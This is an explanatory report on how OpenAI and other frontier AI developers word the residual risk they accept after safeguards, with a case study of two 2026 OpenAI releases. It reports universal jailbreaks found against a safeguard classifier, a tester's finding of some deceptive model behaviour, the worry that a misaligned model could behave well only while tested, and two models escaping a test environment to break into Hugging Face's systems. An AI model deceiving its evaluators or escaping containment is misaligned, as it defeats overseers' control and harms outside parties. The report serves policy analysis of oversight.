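# How frontier AI developers word the risk they accept after safeguards

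## What an acceptance standard is and how one could be breached

Frontier AI developers are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many of them publish a safety framework, a policy for managing severe risks from those models, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or an AI system that escapes human control. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

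A framework describes the abilities that make a model dangerous enough to need safeguards, such as refusals, monitoring and limits on access. It also needs an acceptance standard, the wording that defines when those safeguards are good enough for the developer to go ahead. The standard is usually a short phrase, which differs between developers. The choice of words heavily affects whether anyone outside the company could show that a developer broke its standard.

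### From a dangerous ability to a decision

*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, explains that a typical framework has two thresholds in sequence. The capability threshold describes an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the developer released the model without extra protection. When a model crosses it, the developer adds safeguards and then uses the acceptance standard to decide whether the protected model is safe enough to release or train further.

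Risk here means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) distinguish inherent risk, the level before any safeguards, from residual risk, the level that remains with safeguards in place.

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is good at biology. Under the developer's framework, a model crosses the capability threshold if it can help someone with a basic science degree make a known pathogen. Before release, staff ask two groups of volunteers to plan the same harmless laboratory task, as a stand-in for the dangerous one. The baseline group, which has only a search engine, gets 25 per cent of the steps right, and the group with the model gets 60 per cent. The difference of 35 percentage points is the uplift, the increase the model gives to someone's ability. The staff conclude that the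 model has crossed the threshold.

The developer now adds safeguards. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, screens messages with a smaller model called a classifier, and watches for suspicious accounts. It also secures the model's weights, the stored numbers that make up the model, because a thief with a copy could remove the refusals. Then it hires fifty specialists to spend a month trying to get past these safeguards. Two of them each extract useful answers on one stage of the work, but nobody extracts the whole procedure.

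Someone must now choose whether to accept the residual risk or commit more resources to reducing it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls this person the "risk owner", a term from safety engineering. The test results alone do not decide this, because two partial successes in a month might mean that the safeguards are strong, or that a group that kept trying would get through within a year. Managers who disagree about whether to release could cite the same numbers, and the acceptance standard is supposed to settle which of them is right.

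An acceptance standard cannot rule out all risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that companies necessarily accept some risk whenever they decide to release a model, and gives the example of a release that raises the risk of a malicious actor acquiring a biological weapon by 0.01 per cent. A capability threshold does not set the acceptable level of risk either, since a capability is only a proxy for risk. The volunteer trial measured how much the model helps, but not how many people want to make a pathogen, whether they have a laboratory, or how many deaths would follow. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers nevertheless rely mostly on capability thresholds to decide what risk to accept, and that this makes safeguards harder to justify and calibrate because they are not tied to a concrete accident or harm.

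### The Seoul commitments

Individual companies produced the first frameworks in late 2023. On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a shared set of voluntary promises, at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed, including Amazon, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025.

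Under paragraph II of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in full by AGORA, companies set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Under paragraph IV, a company whose model reaches a threshold will continue "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". If no safeguards can keep the risk below the thresholds, the company will not develop or deploy the model. The UK government repeated this promise in its press release.

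The signatories do the assessing themselves and choose what a threshold measures, which may be a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting of deployment or some other factor. The text ends with the line "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but doesn't specify who should be able to do this. Companies may withhold details from the public if disclosure would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share those details with trusted actors such as their home governments.

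The companies did not agree on a level of risk either. In a footnote to its comparison of the twelve frameworks, METR says there is "no consensus or clear framework for determining what counts" as acceptable. So the Seoul text gave the industry a common structure but left the acceptable level of risk undefined, and each company defined it in its own words. Some of that wording has since acquired legal force.

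### Outcome, process and judgement terms

*Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (Coglianese, 2019) presents a study for the US National Academies that divides safety rules into those that command means, such as "install a particular type of valve", and those that command ends, such as "avoid a transportation accident". Rules on means may be easier to follow and enforce, while rules on ends leave firms more freedom but can be hard for a regulator to monitor.

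Acceptance standards divide the same way, into outcome terms and process terms, but because developers write the rules for themselves, they can also use judgement terms. An outcome term describes the state of the world, such as how likely a harm is. A process term describes steps, such as writing a report or meeting a deadline. A developer satisfies a judgement term when a named person or body concludes that the condition holds. The examples below are invented.

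| Kind of term | Example | What breaches it | What would show the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | "Our model will not raise the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack by more than 1 in 10,000." | The chance rises by more than that. | A credible estimate of the chance with and without the model |
| Process | "We will publish a report on our safeguards before each release." | The company releases a model with no report. | The release date and the missing report |
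| Judgement | "We will release a model only if our safety committee concludes that the residual risk is acceptable." | The company releases without that conclusion, or the committee does not honestly hold it. | Minutes, messages or testimony from inside the company |

Other industries use both kinds of acceptance standard. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour, which is an outcome term. Koessler and colleagues also list the rule that a firm must use the "best available technology", which is closer to a process term. British safety law often uses a third standard, that risk be "as low as reasonably practicable". As Feakins and colleagues describe it, a risk owner may go ahead if they judge that the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.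 The decision therefore depends largely on their judgement, although a regulator can dispute it.

An outcome term is only as good as the measurement behind it, though it looks like the strictest of the three. Bennear and Coglianese give the example of New Zealand's building code in *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, published in The Regulatory Review. The code set outcomes for durability and stability but not for weatherproofing. According to one study, builders met it with cheaper materials that let in the rain, and as many as tens of thousands of homes rotted. A developer could likewise meet a limit on what it measures while the danger grows elsewhere.

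Judgement terms resemble satisfaction clauses in contract law. In the California Supreme Court case *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), a property developer had agreed to buy land, provided that an agent obtained leases "satisfactory to the purchaser". The seller backed out, arguing that the clause left the buyer free to withdraw and that he had therefore promised nothing. The court held the contract binding. It explained that when a clause concerns commercial quality, operative fitness or mechanical utility, the test is whether a reasonable person would be satisfied. If the clause concerns taste or judgement, the party's own decision stands as long as he made it in good faith. The court treated the leases as a matter of judgement because so many factors affect their value.

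Comparing a voluntary safety framework to a land sale is only an analogy. If accepting residual risk is like checking that a machine works, a critic can argue that no reasonable person would have accepted the risk. If it is more like evaluating a lease, the critic has to prove that the committee did not believe its own conclusion. This second test, of good faith, seems to fit better because a release decision involves at least as many factors as a lease. A critic would find it much harder to win under that test.

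Real sentences often mix the three kinds of term. Paragraph IV of the Seoul text refers to an outcome, residual risk below a threshold, but the words "only if they assess" make it a judgement term. A company that assessed the risk honestly but got the answer wrong has kept that promise. The paragraph's final promise, not to develop or deploy where safeguards cannot keep risk below the thresholds, has no such words, so it reads as an outcome term.

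### Five questions to put to any wording

The same five questions apply to every acceptance standard, whatever its phrasing:

1. What quantity does it limit?
2. To how much?
3. Compared with what?
4. On what evidence?
5. Who decides?

British nuclear regulation sets limits on the risk of death of a member of the public. Above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year that risk is "unacceptable", and below 1 in a million it is "broadly acceptable". The limits are absolute, so a plant is not judged by whether it is safer than other plants. The regulator publishes the figures, and the operator cannot adjust them to suit a new reactor. Similarly, Ziosi and colleagues note that the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic aviation accidents.

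An AI developer's standard can limit absolute risk, the total risk from a model, or marginal risk, what the model adds to a world that already contains other tools and other companies' models. Suppose five developers each promise that their next model will add no more than a tenth to the risk existing at the time. If they release their models in turn and each adds the full tenth, all five keep their promise, but the total risk rises by about 61 per cent (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". It also gives the case against a fixed historical baseline, which could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards.

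Evidence is the industry's weakest point. Nuclear engineers can often use records of how frequently components fail, whereas estimates of risk from frontier AI are mostly qualitative, and any numbers tend to come from asking experts. Some developers plan to present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Ziosi and colleagues add that frameworks often lack a safety margin, an allowance for tests that missed something or safeguards that later fail. In the invented biology case, such a margin would mean treating the two partial successes as a sign that the fifty specialists missed other routes.

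### A breach, and a breach that outsiders can show

The word "breach" has two uses in this field. In the Seoul text, a model breaches a threshold by exceeding it, which is not misconduct but triggers the next step. A developer breaches an acceptance standard by going ahead when its own condition for doing so is not met. This second kind of breach is a broken promise, though people outside the company may never be able to prove it.

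*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes an information gap between the staff who carry out a framework and nearly everyone else, including customers, governments and sometimes the company's own board. It sorts the evidence a reviewer could use into four types. Structural information, such as published policies and organisation charts, shows how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural information includes internal reports and system documentation. Operational information comes from sources such as staff interviews, and technical information from codebases and monitoring systems. The public sees some of the structural information and whatever else the company decides to release.

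Outsiders can sometimes check whether a company has breached a process term, such as the Seoul promise to publish a framework by early 2025. In December 2025, METR's public index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still listed four of the original sixteen signatories as having published none: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. A company that disagreed needed only to point to its document.

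Outcome terms about rare disasters are far harder to test, even for a regulator with full access. If a developer promises to stay within the table's limit of 1 in 10,000 per year, but its model's true effect is ten times higher, at 1 in 1,000, the chance that ten years pass without the model contributing to an attack is still 0.999 to the tenth power, or about 99.0 per cent. For a developer exactly at the limit, it is 99.9 per cent. An observer who sees ten years without such an attack therefore learns almost nothing about which of the two developers kept its promise.

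Outsiders can also test a released model. An independent researcher might, for example, get past the safeguards of the invented biology model and extract the whole procedure. The researcher's record of the conversation would prove a breach if the developer had promised that no user could obtain the procedure. But if the developer had promised only that its committee found the residual risk acceptable, it could reply that the committee expected and accepted occasional failures. The record would then show that the safeguards are imperfect, but not that the developer broke its promise.

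Companies can claim to have kept commitments even when the public cannot check. Sixteen companies signed a set of voluntary commitments to the White House, in three phases starting in 2023. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), only the commitment on public reporting came with a means for the public to verify what a company had done. The study warns that the whole exercise loses integrity if companies then declare themselves compliant.

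An independent reviewer with access to internal records would help to a limited extent. Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework is good enough to control the risk. A company with a lax standard can pass a compliance review every year. Even with access to internal records, the reviewer may have to report that compliance is impossible to determine if a commitment is open to interpretation and no internal document settles its meaning.

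## OpenAI: safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm

OpenAI will not deploy a model with dangerous capabilities until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This acceptance standard comes from version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April. When OpenAI (2026) added a separate document on legal compliance in May 2026, it described the framework as still the foundation of its approach. That August it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, but it had not published a new version by early December.

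OpenAI gives no figure for how much is sufficient. A group of its leaders forms a view on each model, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision.

### Severe harm and the two thresholds

OpenAI defines a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A cyberattack that cost its victims one billion dollars would fall outside this definition, though the company has other policies for lesser harms. OpenAI tracks model capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. Each area has two capability thresholds. A model reaches High if it makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

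| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and executes novel attacks from a high-level goal |
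| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

Before OpenAI deploys a High model, safeguards must sufficiently minimize the associated risk. For a Critical model, they must also do so during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI had not written its Critical standards in April 2025, so it promised to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified those standards. It designated its first Critical model, Astra, in September 2026 (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

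The word "associated" limits the promise to the particular risk that OpenAI links to the threshold, which for High in biology is more frequent attacks by non-state groups using known agents. The required safeguards also differ by area. A model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before external release, and against the model's own behaviour before large-scale use inside the company. For High self-improvement, the framework's table of requirements lists only security controls.

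### From a Safeguards Report to a decision

OpenAI's staff begin by listing the plausible ways in which a planned deployment could lead to severe harm. They choose safeguards for each one. For every safeguard they then pick a way to measure how well it works and an efficacy threshold, the level of performance it has to reach. The results go into a Safeguards Report, which should contain:

- the routes to severe harm, each matched with safeguards and security controls;
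- details of how effective those safeguards are;
- an assessment of the residual risk;
- any notable limitations of the information.

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reads the report and assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient. It bases this on four inputs:

- the model's level of capability in the area;
- the associated risks, as OpenAI's threat model describes them, with expert advice where needed;
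- the safeguards in place and how well they work;
- the baseline risk from other companies' deployed models, including any public evidence about their safeguards.

The text does not list a model's benefits among the factors the group considers, so it gives the group no basis for accepting more risk from a more useful product. It does not list cost either, unlike the British standard of "as low as reasonably practicable", which takes cost into account. The group does promise to "strive" for recommendations that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still mitigating the risk.

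It then recommends deployment if it is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. If it is unsure, it can ask for more tests. If it finds the safeguards insufficient, it can recommend stronger ones or different conditions of deployment, such as a release to fewer customers.

All of these are recommendations. The chief executive or a delegate makes "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks", and can do so without the group's participation. The chief executive or delegate also appoints the group's members and chair. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse decisions.

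If the Advisory Group, which is responsible for assessing the safeguards, found them insufficient and the chief executive released the model anyway, a critic could say that OpenAI had broken its promise not to deploy until the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI could answer that the chief executive disagreed with the advice and accepted the residual risk, as the framework allows. The text supports both readings. The breach would be clear only if the chief executive also believed that the safeguards were inadequate, which an outsider could hardly prove. Although "sufficiently minimize" sounds like a test of outcomes, OpenAI's procedure makes it a matter of judgement.

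### Where the measurable limits are

The efficacy thresholds are the closest this procedure comes to a fixed limit, but staff set them separately for each safeguard, and the framework does not specify any of them.

Appendix C gives examples of how OpenAI could show that malicious users cannot cause severe harm. For each plausible known route to that harm, OpenAI could make one or more of three claims. It could claim robustness, meaning that users cannot extract the dangerous ability even with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals. It could claim that monitoring catches misusers before they reach "an unacceptable scale of harm". Or it could claim that only trustworthy people have access. The appendix has a similar list for a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions. For example, OpenAI could claim that the model cannot act autonomously,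 or that people and other AI systems reliably detect and stop its harmful actions.

The appendix says these claims must "sufficiently" address every known route, so it explains "sufficiently minimize" by repeating the word "sufficiently". Some of the suggested measurements could easily be given numbers, such as how often hired attackers succeed with given resources, how long OpenAI takes to patch a new jailbreak, or how many accounts a tester can open without detection. OpenAI gives no numbers and warns against treating the examples as a definitive checklist, so a release would not be a breach just because it lacked a particular safeguard from the appendix.

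The invented biology model from the previous section shows why the missing thresholds matter. Two of the fifty specialists extracted partial help from it, so its safeguards would have passed if staff had set the efficacy threshold at "no specialist extracts the whole procedure", but failed if they had set it at "no specialist extracts useful help with any stage".

Outsiders could tell which threshold applied only if OpenAI published it. For major deployments, the company promises to publish the scope of its testing, its capability results and its reasoning for the decision. For models beyond High, it also promises information about the safeguards. It does not promise to publish the Safeguards Report or the thresholds, and it may redact or summarise what it does release. Outsiders could see that OpenAI had broken these promises if it published nothing after a major release, but probably not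 if it published a vague summary.

In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI advertised "stronger requirements for what it means to 'sufficiently minimize'" risk. The requirements did become more detailed, with the addition of Safeguards Reports. But they mostly govern what staff must analyse and write down, and do not specify how much risk may remain.

### The risk score in the 2023 version

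OpenAI's first version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published on 18 December 2023, had a firmer-looking rule: "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed." OpenAI could continue to develop a model only if it scored "high" or below.

The scores ran from low to critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In the last category, a model scored medium if it helped existing experts create a known threat. It scored high if it helped anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, to do the same, or if it enabled an expert to develop a new threat. Staff ran the same evaluations on the model with and without its safeguards, called mitigations in that version, and entered both results on a scorecard. Qualified independent third parties would audit the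 evaluations.

OpenAI restated the deployment rule on 7 February 2025 in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris summit (OpenAI, 2025), then replaced it less than ten weeks later. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate safeguards, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". The change was smaller than this suggests, because the old limit applied to the score after safeguards. OpenAI could already release a highly capable model if its safeguards brought the score down to medium, and an example scenario in the 2023 text describes such a release. The larger change was in how OpenAI tested whether the safeguards were good enough.

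| Question | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What quantity does the standard limit? | The model's risk score with safeguards in place | The risk of severe harm associated with the threshold |
| To how much? | "Medium" to deploy, "high" to develop further | "Sufficiently minimize", with no figure |
| Compared with what? | In biology, existing resources such as textbooks and search engines | For capability, the tools of 2021 or OpenAI's own research in 2024; for safeguards, partly other companies' models |
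| On what evidence? | The same capability tests, with and without safeguards | A Safeguards Report with an assessment of each safeguard |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or a delegate, whom the board can overrule | The same |

Outsiders could check compliance more easily under the old rule. If OpenAI had published a post-mitigation score of "high" and released the model, the scorecard alone would have shown the breach. If it had published "medium", a researcher who found that the released model guided undergraduates through making a known pathogen could have argued from OpenAI's definitions that the true score was "high". Under version 2, the same researcher can show that a safeguard failed but has no published level to compare the failure with.

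Still, the score was not an independent measurement. OpenAI's staff designed and ran the evaluations, its leadership made the final decisions on the scorecard, and the company called its own thresholds speculative. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who welcomed the first version, noted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the framework depended on OpenAI following its intent and not gaming the metrics.

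The test was also poor. Suppose the developer in the biology example repeats its volunteer trial with the safeguarded model. The model refuses dangerous questions, so the volunteers get 27 per cent of the steps right, barely more than the 25 per cent for the group with a search engine. The score drops to medium, although a skilled attacker might get past the refusals in an afternoon. The 2023 text did tell staff to look for the "worst known case" even with safeguards in place, which could have caught this. But in the change log of version 2, OpenAI calls re-running capability evaluations on a safeguarded model a "flawed approach". Version 2 directs staff to assess whether each safeguard holds up under attack, which is a better test, but outsiders can check less of the result.

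Version 2 also drops the promise of an audit. Third parties now test capabilities or safeguards if OpenAI decides that a deployment warrants it and suitable testers are available. To show that a release without outside testing broke a promise, someone would have to show that OpenAI thought such testing was warranted and had testers available.

### When a competitor releases a dangerous model

OpenAI reserves the right to change its safeguards in response to other companies. Its reasoning is that a competitor who releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards raises the risk to everyone, and so limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it could adjust the level it requires in that area. It sets three conditions:

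- It assesses that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate this.

Outsiders can see whether OpenAI has published an acknowledgement, but they would struggle to tell whether a missing one is a breach. It is a breach only if OpenAI has lowered its requirements, and outsiders do not know what those requirements were.

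Researchers could partly check the comparison with the competitor. They can attack both released models to see whose safeguards fail more easily, and check whether OpenAI has shared any information to support its claim. They can't compare how quickly the two companies ban suspicious users or how well each protects its model weights. OpenAI assesses the overall level of risk itself, so a critic would have to show that the company did not believe its own conclusion.

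The clause may matter less than it appears to, because the Advisory Group's ordinary assessment already includes baseline risk from other deployments as one of its four inputs. The group could find safeguards sufficient partly because a competitor's model already offers the same dangerous help. OpenAI would not need to call that an adjustment, so none of the three conditions would apply. Even an insider would probably struggle to tell an adjusted requirement from an ordinary finding, because the framework never states the normal level.

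Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. The clause does cover Critical systems. It allows OpenAI to adjust the safeguards for those systems but does not exempt them from the rest of the framework.

### What the critics object to

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, calls the High standard "super vague" in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He argues that sufficiently minimizing the risk would be the right goal at any level of danger, so the phrase doesn't specify what High requires. He also finds no statement of how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The biology threshold is also vague, since it could refer to a model that enables 0.01 per cent of novices to make a weapon or one that enables all of them.

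He is most worried about misaligned models. Several of the illustrative assessments in Appendix C rely on a model's behavior in tests or in past use. A model hiding its intentions could behave well throughout testing and take a harmful action only rarely after deployment. OpenAI could therefore complete such an assessment and learn little about the danger.

Stein-Perlman nevertheless prefers version 2 to its predecessor. He thinks it relates tests to safeguards more sensibly, and he agrees with OpenAI that the old post-mitigation test was inadequate. He calls the new conditional wording on third-party audits "weaker but more honest", because he says OpenAI ignored its earlier promise of them. He also welcomes the clause on competitors, since he considers a promise to announce lower safeguards and share evidence better than no promise. But he does not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than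 the other developer. He thinks the company will do what its leadership wants, and that neither the Advisory Group nor the board would succeed in stopping it.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) offer a more systematic critique in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They use affordance theory, which began in psychology as an account of what objects make possible for people, depending on what those people can and want to do. They classify passages from the framework by whether each one requests, demands, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows an action by the chief executive, the Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. Demands and refusals are the strongest because nobody can work around them. The researchers also compare OpenAI's list of dangers with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts AI risks into 24 categories, to see which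 dangers the framework covers.

They reach three findings:

- The framework requests evaluation of a small minority of AI risks and demands evaluation of none.
- It encourages OpenAI to deploy models with "medium" capabilities for severe harm.
- It allows the chief executive to deploy even more dangerous models, especially if other developers do so.

The finding about the chief executive is well supported, since the researchers can quote the sentences that let one person reject the Advisory Group's advice or proceed without it. The finding about demands is less convincing. Part of their argument is that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", but by that reasoning no written policy could demand anything. Their tables of classified passages also omit the best candidate for a demand, the statement that High systems "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize" the risk.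 Including it might not have changed their conclusion, because OpenAI decides what is sufficient, but readers would want to see how they classified it.

The paper's evidence on "medium" capabilities is that version 2 drops the label, which OpenAI says played no operational part in its work. But the 2023 version also allowed the release of medium models, and a rule that no longer mentions them seems to allow their release more than encourage it. The paper is also out of date in describing the chief executive, Sam Altman, as co-leading the board's safety committee. It cites the 2024 notice of the committee's formation, but OpenAI removed him that September.

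Even if OpenAI follows its framework, the public cannot deduce from the text that any particular safeguard is in place. This conclusion is narrower than the paper's title, but still important. OpenAI may apply strong safeguards to every model it releases, and nothing in the analysis shows otherwise.

### The case for judgement

OpenAI has good reasons not to publish a fixed list of required safeguards. Safeguards work in combination, so the right level for one depends on the others. A biology model that only vetted vaccine laboratories can use may need fewer refusals than one open to the public, and quick monitoring can compensate for an occasional jailbreak. A single pass mark for refusals would probably be too strict for the laboratory model or too lax for the public one.

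A fixed test can also measure the wrong thing. The 2023 rule was easier to check than its replacement, but for sixteen months it directed OpenAI to use a measurement that the company later called flawed. A developer could have passed the test with a model whose refusals failed under the first serious attack.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and says it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. When a model can do things no earlier model could, there is no record of past failures to draw on, so someone has to decide how to interpret incomplete results.

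These arguments support choosing safeguards and thresholds case by case, but they do not justify keeping the thresholds private afterwards. OpenAI's procedure already calls for an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, so the company could publish the threshold and the result when it releases a model. For the invented biology model, it might write that the threshold was that fifty specialists working for a month must not extract the whole procedure, and that in the test two of them obtained partial help. The next model could have a different threshold, and readers could see whether it was lower.

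Some of these figures, such as the number of accounts a person can open before OpenAI notices, would help attackers, so the company could show those only to trusted reviewers. It has already started to bring some in. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. If such reviewers could see each threshold before the tests began, OpenAI would still decide what counts as sufficient, but it could not change a threshold after seeing the results without the reviewers knowing.

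## Two OpenAI releases held against its own text

Two OpenAI releases tested version 2 of the Preparedness Framework in 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was the first it designated Critical. Both times OpenAI announced that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. Critics could doubt this but couldn't disprove it, because OpenAI had not published an acceptable level of risk. Arguments about compliance have therefore concerned which safeguards a classification triggers and what OpenAI must do before it continues work on a model.

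### GPT-5.3-Codex and the misalignment safeguards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model on 5 February, says the company had no definitive evidence that the model had High cybersecurity capability. But the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. In one, a set of simulated network attacks, it completed 80 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 53 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI could not rule out High capability, so it treated the model as High.

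Within days The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards against a misaligned model that this classification triggers. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the group also alleged a breach of SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied.

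The dispute is about one row of a table in version 2. One column describes the risks of a model that is High in cybersecurity, and the next lists what OpenAI will do about them. One item on the list requires High-standard safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no exceptions, and refers to Appendix C for examples. In the risk column, however, OpenAI warns in a sentence beginning "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" that a model able to bypass its internal controls could weaken the company's control over every other risk. A model has long-range autonomy if it can carry out a long series of actions, such as those needed to complete a cyberattack, without a person directing it.

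OpenAI called this wording "ambiguous" in a note in the system card. It said it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models that combine High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, which it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had.

| Question | The critics' reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the safeguards? | High cyber capability and large-scale internal use | Both of those, plus long-range autonomy |
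| What does the sentence on autonomy do? | It explains one of the risks | It limits when the safeguards apply |
| Did GPT-5.3-Codex need them? | Yes | No |

The table gives OpenAI's reading some support. Each safeguard presumably responds to a risk in the neighbouring column, and the only risk there that involves a misaligned model also mentions autonomy.

Appendix C of the framework counts against the reading that the misalignment requirement covers only autonomous models. The first way it gives to satisfy the requirement is to show that the model cannot act autonomously, which OpenAI could never show for a model covered under that reading. The critics read the requirement as covering every High cyber model, in which case OpenAI could use this option for the less autonomous ones. Their reading therefore fits the whole document better.

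On the critics' reading, OpenAI would need a Safeguards Report with evidence that the model lacks autonomy or that other protections are adequate, whereas OpenAI's own reading required it only to judge that the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated such autonomy in those substitute tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

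The evidence in the system card is mixed. OpenAI describes the model's results in the simulated attacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy and operational consistency". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in a benchmark run by Irregular, a security company. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy is also demanding, since it includes deceiving people when an attack requires it.

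Zvi Mowshowitz, who considers the clause unambiguous, argues in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that OpenAI broke its framework even under the company's own reading of the clause. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability. It could not rule out long-range autonomy either, so the same caution would have triggered the safeguards. This is a good argument that OpenAI was inconsistent, but it is weaker as an argument for breach because Version 2 lists autonomy as a subject for research and sets no High threshold for it, so OpenAI had not promised to apply the same caution there.

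If the safeguards did apply, OpenAI nearly conceded that it lacked an important one. It had been monitoring its staff's use of its coding models for five months, but not in real time, and it wrote that this monitoring would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". OpenAI could still have relied on another claim from Appendix C, such as evidence that the model was well aligned. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found low but nonzero rates of deceptive behaviour. To show a breach, a critic would still need to know whether OpenAI had written a misalignment report before its staff began using the model widely.

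Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. OpenAI promised to make its meaning explicit in a future version of the plan. Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on The Midas Project's tracking of such cases, points out that no independent body can settle such a disagreement before a model ships.

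California has taken no known action. The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI probably broke the law but sees a drawback in enforcing it here, because the state would be punishing a company for making a good commitment and being honest about not meeting it.

The system card's jailbreak results look worse for OpenAI than its autonomy results. Testers spent 1,375 hours attacking one safeguard, a model that screens conversations, and found six complete universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of prohibited requests. The UK AI Security Institute found another in about ten hours. OpenAI decided that the six were "not blocking" and that it had sufficiently minimized the risk. It argued that new jailbreaks would be hard to discover, that monitoring would still catch people who used them, and that it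 could respond quickly to any that became public.

Mowshowitz called these defences far behind what OpenAI needed, but he accused OpenAI of violating the misalignment clause. The framework had no wording on jailbreaks that he could use to show a violation. If OpenAI had promised that no outside tester would find a universal jailbreak within a hundred hours, the institute's result would have proved a breach.

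### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...*, Nolan (2026) reports that several specialists said the models might already be Critical, in which case OpenAI should have halted development.

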